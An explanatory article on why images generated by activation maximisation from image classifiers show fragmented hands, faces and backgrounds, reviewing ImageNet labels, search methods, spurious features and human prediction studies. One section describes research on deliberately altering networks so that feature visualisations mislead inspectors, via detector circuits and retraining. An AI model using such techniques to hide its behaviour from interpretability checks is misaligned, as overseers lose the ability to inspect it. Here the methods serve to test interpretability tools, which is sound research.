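# Why images generated from an image classifier have malformed hands, faces and backgrounds

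## How an image is generated from a classifier

An image classifier is a neural network trained to assign a photograph one of a fixed set of labels, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". It gives the photograph a score for each label. Feature visualisation, also called activation maximisation, uses the same network to produce pictures. A program starts from random noise and gradually changes the pixels to raise one of those scores or some other number inside the network. Researchers treat the resulting picture as evidence of what the network has learned to detect.

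The generated images often contain recognisable eyes, fur, fingers or wheels that do not join into one face, hand or car. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the technique, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe images for the label "bell pepper" that show scattered segments of pepper instead of a single pepper. They ask whether the network learned the whole vegetable or only its shiny green skin. There are three possible explanations. The classifier may not have learned where the parts of an object lie relative to one another (*not learned*). It may have learned this but still give a high score to an image with the parts in the wrong places (*not required*). Or a whole object may score higher, but the search fails to find it (*not reached*). Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of both the classifier and the search.

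### From pixels to class scores

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined the network InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, unit by unit. The network receives a photograph, such as one of a dog, as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer slides small filters over this grid. At each position, a filter multiplies the nearby values by fixed weights and adds up the products. Most of the filters give a high result on an edge or a contrast of colours. Every later layer repeats the operation on the previous layer's output and sets negative results to zero. The layers combine edges into curves, curves into circles and, after several more layers, eyes, snout and fur into dog heads.

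A *unit* is one number computed inside the network, which rises when a particular pattern is present. For example, a curve detector's response at one spot near the dog's ear is a unit. A *channel* is the same detector applied at every position, which gives a map of responses that are high along the ear and jaw and low on the lawn behind.

The *receptive field* of a unit is the region of the image that can affect it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width from two properties of each layer, the number of neighbouring values k that the layer combines and the step s by which it moves along:

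`width = 1 + sum over layers of (k − 1) × (product of the steps of all earlier layers)`

A unit's receptive field is 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 8 pixels wide after a filter three values wide, an operation two wide that moves in steps of two, and another filter three wide. The field grows quickly with depth because the step sizes of successive layers multiply. Early units cannot encode how an ear relates to a tail because no early unit's field contains both.

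The two-wide operation in that example is typically *pooling*, which combines responses from several positions into one number. Suppose four neighbouring responses are 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4. Max pooling passes on the largest, 0.9, and average pooling passes on their mean, 0.4. In both cases, the position of the 0.9 is lost. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives the derivative of max pooling, which is zero everywhere except at the position with the largest response, so only that position receives a signal to change when the network runs in reverse.

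InceptionV1 ends by averaging each of its last channels over the whole image. It then computes a *class score*, or logit, for each label as a weighted sum of those averages. The softmax function converts these raw scores S into probabilities, P(c) = exp S(c) / Σ exp S(j), where the sum runs over all labels j. If a photo of a dog scores 12 for "beagle" and 10 for "basset", beagle gets about seven times the probability of basset.

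### ImageNet and its 1,000 labels

Most of the classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a 2009 collection of labelled photographs whose categories follow WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy. The relevant version has 1,000 labels and was used in the annual contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that this version has over a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

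None of the 1,000 labels is for a hand, a finger or a human face. The closest ones in the *IMAGENET 1000 Class List* from WekaDeeplearning4j, a deep-learning software package, are for things people put on them, such as "mitten", "thimble", "mask" and "face powder". The label "ear" refers to a spike of grain, and "hip" to the fruit of a rose. By contrast, 398 labels are for animals, including 118 for dog breeds, and car wheels have their own label. A few labels are for landscapes, including "lakeside", "valley" and "seashore".

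People nonetheless appear in many of the photographs. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, found at least one human face in 17% of 1.43 million ImageNet images, although only three labels name people ("scuba diver", "bridegroom" and "baseball player"). When they covered every face with a grey box, in both the training and test images, the accuracy of a range of networks fell by one percentage point at most. So a network can do nearly all of the ImageNet task without ever having encountered a human face, and the labels put very little pressure on it to learn how one fits together. It may still learn something about faces when the training images include them. Nguyen and colleagues mention a unit in CaffeNet, a copy of the early ImageNet classifier AlexNet, that responds to the faces of both humans and lions. Hands presumably also appear incidentally,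 for example holding a violin or a hammer.

### The search

The generating procedure is short.

1. Fill an image with random values.
2. Run the classifier on it and read off the chosen response.
3. Compute the gradient of that response with respect to the pixels: for every pixel value, how fast the response would change if that value rose slightly.
4. Move every pixel value a small way in the direction that raises the response, and go back to step 2.

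The loop ends after a set number of rounds, or once the response has reached a threshold or stopped growing. Step 3 uses backpropagation, the same calculation used to train the network, but the loop changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. For CaffeNet, which takes images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, each round adjusts 154,587 numbers.

In symbols, the procedure looks for

`x* = argmax [ a(x) − R(x) ]`

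Here x is an image, written as a long list of pixel values. The term a(x) is the chosen response of the classifier to that image. R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image departs from what photographs are like; it is one form of *image prior*, the general name for any rule or trained model that steers the search towards images resembling photographs. "Argmax" means the image for which the bracket is largest, and x* is the name of that image. The update in step 4 becomes

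`x(t+1) = x(t) + ε₁ ∂a/∂x − ε₂ ∂R/∂x`

where x(t) is the image after t rounds, ∂a/∂x and ∂R/∂x are the gradients of the response and the penalty at that image, and ε₁ and ε₂ are step sizes, which experimenters choose by trial.

The best image can be calculated by hand when the response is a weighted sum of the pixels, a(x) = w·x + b, and the penalty is λ‖x‖², which Simonyan and colleagues used to discourage large pixel values. The gradient of a(x) − λ‖x‖² is w − 2λx, which is zero at x = w/(2λ). The best image is therefore a scaled copy of the weights, so a first-layer edge filter yields an undistorted picture of an edge.

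Deeper in the network, the gradient depends on the current image, and the unit's response has many separate peaks. Climbing leads to a nearby peak, but a higher one may exist elsewhere. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) started the search for each unit from nine different random images and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with closely similar responses. But their networks had three layers and worked on 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images, so the result is weak evidence about a classifier with 1,000 labels. Even if the starts agreed, they could all miss the same image with a higher response.

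### Choosing what to maximise

The response a(x) can be almost any number the network computes. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists the usual choices in a common notation, in which x and y give the position, z the channel and k the label.

| Target | Response to raise | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | layer[x, y, z] | One pattern, inside one receptive field |
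| Channel | layer[:, :, z], over all positions | The same pattern wherever it fits |
| Layer (DeepDream) | layer[:, :, :]², over all positions and channels | Whatever the layer already detects, amplified |
| Class score | score[k], before softmax | Evidence for one label, anywhere in the image |

The choice of target affects what should count as a malformed result. Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* come from the channel target, which adds up responses from every position. A field of repeated eyes is a valid result for this target, and is little evidence of whether the network could represent a face. Class scores are a fairer test because a label such as "beagle" names a whole object.

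When the target is a layer, squaring each response a makes strong responses grow fastest, because the gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) applied this to ordinary photographs in *Inceptionism*, the Google blog post behind DeepDream. A cloud that looked slightly like a bird became more birdlike, which made the bird detectors respond more strongly on the next round, until a detailed bird appeared.

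For a label, the search can maximise either the raw score or the probability. Simonyan and colleagues chose the score because the search can raise a probability just by lowering the scores of all the other labels, and the pictures they got from probabilities were poor. *Feature Visualization* also reports better pictures from scores but questions this explanation, suggesting that softmax may just be hard to optimise through. With raw scores, however, Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image made for "hartebeest" is likely to score highly for "impala" too, sometimes even higher, so it may not show what distinguishes a hartebeest.

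The target can also be a sentence. CLIP is a family of models trained to match images with their captions. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers of the same length. Training makes the two lists similar when the image and caption belong together and dissimilar when they do not. To generate an image for "a hand holding an apple", the program computes the sentence's list once, then uses the similarity between that list and the current image's list as a(x). The rest of the procedure is unchanged. The target is no longer restricted to 1,000 labels, so a user can request a hand by name, though a high similarity may not require the hand to have five fingers.

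### What happens without an image prior

Without R(x), the procedure still raises the response, but people can't recognise the object in the resulting image. Nguyen and colleagues show an image made this way for "bell pepper" in CaffeNet. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but it looks like coloured static to a person. *Feature Visualization* reports the same problem for units inside the network, even with carefully tuned step sizes, though traces of the real pattern tend to emerge if the search runs long enough. Part of the cause appears to be that pooling, and filters that move in steps larger than one, create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, and every round adds some of it to the image. The article does not claim that this is the full explanation.

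The static is closely related to the *adversarial example*, an image changed so slightly that people see no difference but the network gives a wrong answer. If the same search starts from a photograph of a school bus, with "ostrich" as the target, it can make the network classify the photograph as an ostrich with hardly any visible change.

Static can receive a high score, so a high score does not require a recognisable part, let alone parts in the right places. Arrangement may still affect the scores of photographs, because static is far from anything in the training data and the network's response to it may reveal little about its response to photographs. But every presentable picture in this literature relies partly on a prior, whether a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, random shifts of the image between rounds, or a second network trained to produce photographs. The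 coherence of such a picture may therefore come from the prior rather than the classifier.

### From 2009 to the present

Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation in 2009, for networks trained without labels. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to ImageNet classifiers in 2013, starting from a blank image instead of noise. In 2015 Mordvintsev and colleagues generated recognisable images of bananas from noise by requiring neighbouring pixels to be correlated, and DeepDream made the technique famous outside the field. *Feature Visualization* collected and refined the methods in 2017, and much of the later work on individual detectors builds on it.

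The technique is still in use, and no longer only on classifiers. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (May 2026), Szokalski and Modrzejewski applied it to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model, which produces pictures by removing noise in many small steps. They compared two kinds of target in the same layer, ordinary channels and features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's responses as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. One ordinary channel gave a mixture of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur that belonged to no particular animal, although the search had raised its response to 14.3, against a normal range of 3 to 5. One of the autoencoder's features gave a clear human figure from several different starts.

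Here, changing the target was enough to turn fragments into a figure, which suggests that some incoherent images come from channels that mix several patterns. The evidence is limited because the pictures were judged by eye and only one layer of one model was studied. A network trained to draw whole pictures may also have learned things about how parts are arranged that a classifier has not. Every search also had to start from an image that the diffusion model had produced with the target feature turned up, and collapsed into noise without it. For the human figure, though, those starting images were mostly plain grey-blue, so the figure probably did not come from them.

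## What goes wrong in hands, faces and backgrounds

Images generated from classifiers have a few recurring defects. Parts repeat or appear detached from the object they belong to, objects merge with things that usually appear alongside them, and backgrounds fill with fragments or with scenery typical of the label. One image often has several of these defects.

### Repeated, detached and fused parts

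Nearly every version of the search produces repetition. The scattered pieces of bell pepper in the 2019 survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune appear under four different image priors, ranging from a penalty on extreme pixel values to a rule that matches small patches of colour to those in photographs. The same researchers had already reported a similar case in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016). A typical ImageNet photograph for "beacon" shows one lighthouse, but images generated for that label contain several lighthouses, or patches of them.

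The number of copies can grow as the search runs. In *Saliency-Driven Class Impressions for Feature Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Tamboli and colleagues (2020) studied "class impressions", images made by raising a class score while randomly rotating, scaling and cropping the image between rounds. Their image for "Madagascar cat", a lemur, clearly showed two animals after 100 rounds, three after 200 and four after 500. A search can raise a class score by making the features in a small area more convincing or by covering more of the image with them, and the researchers observed a mix of both. The 2016 paper gives much the same account of ostriches. Each round's gradient combines changes that sharpen existing ostriches with changes that draw new pieces of ostrich, and the search cannot separate them.

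Nguyen and colleagues noticed detached parts in the results of earlier methods, such as ostrich heads without bodies and eyes without faces. They suggest this happens because a label covers several kinds of photograph. Bell peppers, for example, can be red or green, whole or cut, alone or in a pile. If the target is "bell pepper", one region of the image may develop towards a red pepper and the next towards a green one. The pieces would then fail to fit together even if the network encoded the shape of a pepper perfectly.

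In the best-known example of fused objects, Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images for the label "dumbbell" and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They guessed that the training photographs might never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. In the 2016 paper, a search for "fishing reel" started from a photograph of a fish on grass and added more fish instead of reels. Some of ImageNet's reel photographs show the reel lying next to a fish, so fish may count as evidence for the label.

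Objects appearing together in photographs can't explain every hybrid. DeepDream also produced a "pig-snail", a "camel-bird" and a "dog-fish", and pigs rarely appear in photographs with snails. However, the target for those images was a whole layer of the network, so the search had no single animal to complete.

### Hands

ImageNet has no label for hands, so a hand in a generated image usually accompanies something else. *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018), a survey of visualisation methods, reports that the image for "cell phone" contains both a phone and a human hand, and takes this as a sign that the network has learned to detect both. In at least one network, fingers also raise the score for the tench, a fish.

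Classifiers can assign a label based on companions like these alone. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues collected photographs for 100 labels, including "dumbbell". Each photograph shows something associated with the labelled object but not the object itself, yet at least two of four ImageNet classifiers gave it that object's label. This fits Google's guess about the arms, although the dumbbell photographs may show a different companion, such as gym equipment.

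Training on these labels rewards a network for little more than detecting that a hand is present. No two of the 1,000 labels differ in the number of fingers or in how the thumb joins the palm. A network that responded equally to five fingers and to six would classify images just as accurately, and detecting a patch of skin with a few parallel edges might work as well as detecting a complete hand. Malformed hands are therefore likely even if the search works perfectly. They are weak evidence of how well the network represents objects that do have a label.

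### Faces

Human faces have no label either, but they are common in ImageNet and unevenly spread across its labels. Yang and colleagues found faces in more than half of the photographs for 106 of the labels. Faces appear in 59% of clothing photographs and 48% of musical instrument photographs, but in under 2% of bird photographs. A face is therefore some evidence for "violin" over "goldfinch". That evidence must be largely redundant, though, because networks lose almost no accuracy when every face is covered.

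The same researchers also took networks trained on ImageNet with blurred faces and trained them further to recognise face attributes in photographs of celebrities. These networks did about as well as ones first trained on the original ImageNet photographs. Training on ImageNet's incidental faces therefore seems to help little with such a task, although the further training may have made up for what the blurring removed.

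Training also discourages dependence on complete faces. Yang and colleagues trained the network on a random crop of each photograph, which is a common procedure. A crop can cut off half a dog's head while the label stays "husky", so a network that required both eyes and a snout would make avoidable errors.

Dog faces are a better test than human faces of whether the labels determine how well a generated face is formed. Some of the dog breeds among the labels differ in muzzle length or ear position, so training on them may teach the classifier something about how a dog's face is arranged. If the labels were the only factor, generated dog faces should be better formed than human ones.

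The list of labels seems to be only part of the explanation. Distorted faces also appear in recent images generated from CLIP, which learned from captions. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) applied the search to predicted brain responses, one voxel (a small block of tissue in a brain scan) at a time. For voxels in regions that respond selectively to faces, the images showed clear facial features, particularly eyes and mouths, so parts can dominate even when the target is selective for faces. But a voxel pools the activity of many neurons, and the search used a model's predictions rather than the brain itself, so information about how facial features are arranged could have been lost at either stage.

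### Backgrounds

Backgrounds go wrong in two ways that probably have different causes. Some fill with pieces of objects. In DeepDream pictures made from photographs, towers and pagodas appeared along the horizon, and birds and insects among leaves. Other backgrounds contain plausible scenery that nobody explicitly requested, such as the water around a boat.

A background can help a classifier even if it occurs with many classes. Mountains occur with several labels, but they make "marmot" far more likely than "barber chair", and a classifier with 1,000 options benefits from any clue that rules out most of them. Addepalli and colleagues regard background as a weak feature that the search should suppress, but they are wrong to conclude that it can't distinguish classes just because many may share it.

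Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, measured how common such clues are. They used a robust classifier, trained on adversarial examples so that small pixel changes no longer alter its predicted label. For each of the 1,000 labels, they took the five units in the classifier's second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class score. Five crowd workers per unit then judged whether the pattern it detected belonged to the labelled object, the background or a separate object. In 630 of the 5,000 cases, the majority chose the background or a separate object. There was at least one such unit for 357 labels, and all five were such units for 15 labels.

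They also added noise to the backgrounds of photographs and ran ordinary classifiers on the result. In one test on photographs of the loggerhead, a sea turtle, the accuracy of the network ResNet-50 fell from 97% to 23%. EfficientNet-B7, a more accurate network, lost 35 percentage points on the same photographs. Some of the loss may occur because the noise makes the photographs unlike anything in the training data.

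Neuhaus and colleagues avoided that problem by using unaltered photographs. They first rewrote the class score of a robust classifier as a sum,

`S(c) = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …`

in which each α measures one way in which the training photographs for label c differ from one another. They then started from a plain grey image and searched for one that raised a single α. For "hummingbird", one of these images showed a bird feeder and no bird. Feeders are clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird photographs, and another 15% show part of one.

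To check whether the feeder mattered, they looked for photographs of feeders without hummingbirds. They found many that the robust classifier and three ordinary ones all labelled "hummingbird". Some of these showed bees on the feeder, even though "bee" is also an ImageNet label. Graffiti had the same effect for "freight car", and eucalyptus leaves for "koala". They identified 322 such features across 233 labels. Because they kept only photographs that the classifiers got wrong, the examples show that a feeder can be enough to produce the label "hummingbird", but not how often it is.

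The background also changes when a search edits an image to raise or lower the activation of one unit in the classifier. *DiG-IN* (2023) started from real photographs of fiddler crabs and used a diffusion model to keep the results realistic. Raising one unit's activation added sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand.

In *Probing the Probes* (November 2025), Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke link this scenery to the way people label photographs. For a concept such as "car", they looked for a direction in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, meaning a set of weights that gives the responses in one layer a high weighted sum when a car is present. They found one direction using only whole-image labels, from 50 photographs with a car and 50 without, and another using masks that mark which part of each photograph is car. They then generated images for both directions.

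For the six concepts shown, the whole-image directions produced more water with boats, more road with cars, and more grass or hay with horses. The classifier and the search were the same each time, so the difference must come from the directions. This is a visual impression from few examples, but a separate experiment on 148 concepts supports it. New directions were trained on photographs that did not contain the concept but that the original direction had misclassified as containing it. These new directions still detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the originals and 50% for guessing.

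ImageNet's labels also apply to whole photographs and don't separate the boat from the water. Class scores probably depend on scenery in the same way, although this experiment did not test that by retraining the classifier. If so, the water around a generated boat shows fairly accurately what raises the score, but this doesn't explain the stray pieces of boat in that water.

### What looking at the images can establish

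A recognisable object is good evidence that the classifier holds information about it, if the search had no other source. The search that produced the hummingbird feeder started from a grey image and used no second network trained to draw photographs, so the information about feeders came from the classifier. The absence of a whole object is much weaker evidence that the classifier lacks such information, because the search may have missed the object.

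Generated images are most useful when they suggest a test on real data. In the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe searching for images that would make a captioning network produce "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches but no birds. The researchers then edited the bird out of a photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. They also generated videos for a network that recognises activities, and the frames had little connection to one another. When they shuffled the frames of real videos, the network's top answers stayed much the same. In this case the incoherence of the generated videos did reflect something the network ignores, though that was the order of frames in time rather than position in an image.

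The pictures are hard to interpret without a test of this kind, partly because many are selected examples. The 2016 paper states that some of its figures are hand-picked, and its comparison with earlier methods uses whichever labels earlier researchers had chosen to show. There is also no agreed measure of coherence. Both papers by Nguyen and colleagues describe their comparisons of image quality as subjective, and the survey calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate these methods.

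The same defect can have several causes. An image might contain four eyes because the network has no information about how many eyes a face has, because the target is a channel, which rewards eyes everywhere in the image, or because the target is a unit that responds to several kinds of thing. The prior might also be responsible. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed constraints on the image may introduce biases from outside the network.

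### Three explanations

Nguyen and colleagues asked in 2019 whether the network had learned the whole pepper or only its local parts. They also suggested that the search might cause the malformed images, because it changes pixels individually. This makes distant regions hard to coordinate, and adding another patch of shiny green skin is an easier way to raise the score. In 2016 they had been more confident that classifiers learn the overall structure of objects, because searches that started from an average of similar photographs gave more coherent images. But the average may have supplied some of that structure.

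The three possible explanations for incoherent images make different predictions.

| Explanation | Intact object compared with the same parts rearranged | Better search on the same classifier | Responses inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not learned | Similar scores | Images stay incoherent unless the prior supplies the arrangement | Carry no usable information about arrangement |
| Not required | Similar scores | Images stay incoherent unless the prior supplies the arrangement | Differ between arrangements, with little effect on the score |
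| Not reached | Intact object scores clearly higher | Images become coherent and score higher | Differ between arrangements, and the score depends on the difference |

Different explanations can also apply to different subjects. A classifier might have learned nothing about the number of fingers on a hand, yet encode the layout of a beagle's face in detail. More than one explanation can also apply to the same subject. For example, a classifier might score a whole pepper higher than a broken one, but score three broken peppers higher than either.

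Suppose a search for the image with the highest "bell pepper" score ends with scattered pieces that score 40. If the search failed to reach a whole pepper, some image of a whole pepper must score above 40, and a better search should find it. If a new method produces a perfect pepper that scores 30, its prior probably made the pepper coherent, and the scattered pieces are still the better result by class score.

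## Whether the images show what the network uses on photographs

A malformed image is good evidence about a classifier only if the classifier responds to it much as it responds to photographs. The hummingbird feeder met that condition, because the classifier also gave the label "hummingbird" to real photographs of feeders without birds. Few generated images have been checked this way, so several groups have tested the method itself.

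### Networks altered to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose generated images are unrelated to their behaviour on photographs. In one example, they set out to replace the "feather" unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 with one that would respond to feathers in photographs but produce a picture of a doughnut in the search.

The search starts from noise and ends at a synthetic picture, and no image along the way looks much like a photograph. A small extra network can therefore tell the two kinds of input apart. Geirhos and colleagues trained one to output E = 1 for a photograph and E = 0 for an image from any stage of the search, and it was right 99.49% of the time on new images. They combined its output with the feather response F and the response D of a unit that detects doughnuts:

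`B = max(0, D − kE)`

`C = max(0, F + kE − k)`

`A = B + C`

Here k is any number larger than both responses. Suppose the doughnut response D is 8, the feather response F is 5 and k is 100. For a photograph, B is 0 and C is 5, so the new unit A outputs the feather response. For a generated image, B is 8 and C is 0, so A outputs the doughnut response and the search moves towards an image of a doughnut.

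They copied this circuit for every unit in the last layer, which let them shuffle the pictures among all the labels. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A variant of the circuit made the search produce the Mona Lisa. They also found a method that needs no detector. Generated images usually drive responses far above the levels that photographs reach, so they added units that stay at zero for photographs and switch on only above those levels. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then gave nearly the same picture, and accuracy did not change.

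An inspector could find the added parts by looking at the network's structure. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, removed that weakness by retraining the existing weights. Their training has two goals. It keeps the responses to photographs close to what they were, and it reshapes the response along the route from the starting noise to a target image q* of their choice:

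`response(q) = constant − (γ/2) ‖q* − q‖²`

The gradient of this expression is γ(q* − q), which points straight at the target. With step size ε, each round of the search covers a fraction εγ of the remaining distance. If εγ is one tenth, less than 1% of the distance is left after 50 rounds. The calculation applies to a plain search, but the manipulation also worked in experiments that randomly shifted, scaled and rotated the image between rounds.

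In one of these experiments, which is directly relevant to malformed images, the researchers retrained the "wolf spider" unit of a ResNet-50 so that the search would lead to a photograph of a Dalmatian holding a tennis ball. Accuracy fell by one percentage point, and the unit still separated wolf spiders from other photographs almost perfectly. The search now produced the dog's eyes, its spotted fur and the green of the ball, but it did not arrange them into a whole dog, even though the training had aimed at a single intact photograph.

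Bareeva and colleagues think this happens because convolutional networks, which slide the same filters over the whole image, respond similarly to different arrangements of the same features. They got the opposite result from a vision transformer, which can relate distant patches of an image directly. The image generated from it kept mainly the composition of its target, with shapes resembling sea lions in a rocky scene against a blue background. The comparison is suggestive, but the two networks had different targets and retraining objectives. A smaller convolutional network, ResNet-18, also kept the overall composition of its target, so sliding filters can't be the whole explanation.

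Checking a network's responses to photographs exposes the manipulation. In another experiment, the researchers retrained a weapon detector based on CLIP to disguise its "assault rifle" feature, so that the search produced a penguin. None of the 100 test photographs with the highest responses showed a penguin of that species, and most of them had also been in the top 100 before the retraining.

All of these networks were sabotaged on purpose, which Geirhos and colleagues agree would rarely happen in practice. Sabotage also can't explain the scattered peppers in images generated from an ordinary classifier. The experiments still prove that a network's behaviour on photographs does not determine what the search will find. How much the two differ in a normal network has to be measured.

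### Unaltered networks

Geirhos and colleagues measured this on the standard InceptionV1. They picked ten labels at random, generated ten images for each, and recorded the responses in every layer. They then computed the rank correlation between a layer's responses to a generated image and its responses to a photograph with the same label. The correlation is high when the layer's responses to the two images have a similar order from weakest to strongest. They rescaled the correlation so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs with the same label and 0 is the similarity between two photographs with different labels.

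In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, meaning that a picture generated for "cat" would resemble photographs of cats there no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. The similarity rose in the last third.

Generated images are unlike anything in the training data, and that alone might lower the correlation. To check, the researchers ran the same comparison on two other collections of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, the responses to photographs of the same thing in these collections were still much more similar to each other than the responses to generated images were to those for ImageNet photographs. Unfamiliar subject matter alone therefore does not explain the result.

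Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process photographs. Their measurements don't fully support this, because they tested only one network and one way of generating images, and the similarity rises in the later layers, where the detectors for object parts are. Some of that rise is expected, since the search directly increases the activation of a unit in the last layer.

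Malformed images pose another problem because the correlation compares responses position by position. If a generated image contains a natural eye, ear and patch of fur in the wrong places, the right detectors will respond in the wrong places, and the correlation will be low. The scale allows for some of this, because the positions of parts also vary between photographs with the same label, but perhaps not enough for an image with six eyes. Averaging each channel over the whole image before comparing would help to distinguish unnatural parts from natural parts in unnatural places.

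*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applied the test to images made by starting the search from a photograph instead of noise, and they passed. The network's responses to these images correlated with its responses to photographs better than its responses to the photographs correlated with each other. Changing an image to raise a response therefore does not always push it onto an unnatural path. However, a search that starts from a photograph of a dog begins with the dog's parts already in place, so its success is not evidence that the classifier supplied their arrangement.

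### What a maximum leaves open

Better search methods might narrow this gap, but what any of them can guarantee is limited. Geirhos and colleagues consider a user who knows exactly which images give a unit its highest and lowest responses, and what those responses are, which is more than a real search provides. The user then tries to predict the unit's response to another image.

An example adapted from their proofs uses an image with two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The first unit's response is x₁, the brightness of the left pixel, and the second unit's response is 1 − x₂, where x₂ is the brightness of the right pixel. An image with a white left pixel and a black right pixel gives both units their highest response, 1. The reverse image gives both their lowest, 0. But if both pixels are white, the first unit's response is 1 and the second's is 0. A user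 therefore can't tell from the best and worst images which of the two units produced them.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a unit's response from its generated images can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint between the unit's highest and lowest responses. That guess is never wrong by more than half the range. For any unit and any such method, there is another possible unit with the same best and worst images, and the method gets that unit's response to some input wrong by at least half the range. No method can guarantee a correct answer even about whether a response is nearer the maximum or the minimum.

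Stronger assumptions about the response help less than one might expect. The same limits apply if the response only rises as its inputs rise. If it is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, the guaranteed error might shrink from half the range to a quarter. Exact prediction is possible if the response is constant or is a straight-line function of a single number. If the user knows that the response changes only slowly from one image to the next, they can at least tell from the images whether a response is nearer the top or the bottom of its range.

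The proof concerns the worst case over all possible images, not only photographs. One version covers trained networks, but it allows any training data, so it doesn't show how often training on ImageNet produces two units that share a best image but respond differently to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues do not answer that question. They also report early evidence that some ordinary units are easier to interpret than others. Across 84 units of InceptionV1, people made better predictions about units for which the first steps of the search followed a straighter line. The correlation was modest, at 0.36, and it disappeared when the researchers measured how far the whole route strayed from a straight line.

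The theorem therefore removes a guarantee without showing that predictions from generated images usually fail.

### Predictions by human viewers

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how well people can predict a channel's response from reference images. Each participant saw nine images that strongly raised the response of one InceptionV1 channel and nine that lowered it, then chose which of two new photographs they expected to produce the higher response. The reference images were either synthetic, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, or natural photographs from ImageNet.

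In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) gave participants a harder task. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel and covered part of each copy with a square whose sides were 40% as long as the photograph's. They placed the square where it reduced the response most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher response. If a channel detects dog heads, for example, people should be able to tell from a useful reference image that covering the head reduces the response more than covering the legs.

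| Experiment | Synthetic references | Natural references | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 10 participants | 82% | 92% | Close to 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment, 23 participants | 72% | 91% | Not reported here |
| The same, with a single strongly activating reference | 64% | 73% | Not reported here |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 323 crowd workers | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

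Guessing would give 50% in every row. In the first task, generated images clearly helped, but photographs helped more. This was true for both experts and lay people, and for channels that earlier researchers had picked out as easy to interpret. Photographs may have an advantage because the images to be judged are also photographs, but the generated images are supposed to explain how the network behaves on photographs.

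In the second task, synthetic images raised people's accuracy by only about seven percentage points over having no reference images, and photographs helped just as much. Simple rules did nearly as well. For example, always choosing the copy in which the square hid less of the main object was correct 63% of the time. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the crowd workers.

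Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the first task with natural references in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about what a unit detects. Participants should have had to guess, but they got 60.0% right for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, over 4,320 trials in total. They still had the weakly activating images, so they could rule out an answer by recognising what the unit does not respond to. Some of the 82% in the original experiment may have come from this kind of elimination, and three of its participants said that the weakly activating images had been important to their decisions.

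Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with tasks that participants could not solve by elimination. Participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected a feature to respond, or described the feature in words. The 377 participants whose answers were analysed located features well above chance in all six networks tested, with median scores from 71 to 86 on a scale where chance is 50. They worked from a generated image, nine photographs and maps of the response, so the result supports using these together but doesn't show how much the generated image contributed. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, as the network whose features people described most confidently ranked last of the six for locating them.

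The results also depend on the method and apparently less on the network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine networks and found that size and training had little or no effect. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) repeated the task with covered photographs and a newer way of generating images, and found that the type of reference image did affect accuracy. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives the result for 174 participants. *VITAL* (2025) introduces another new method and also reports that its images did best in a choice task.

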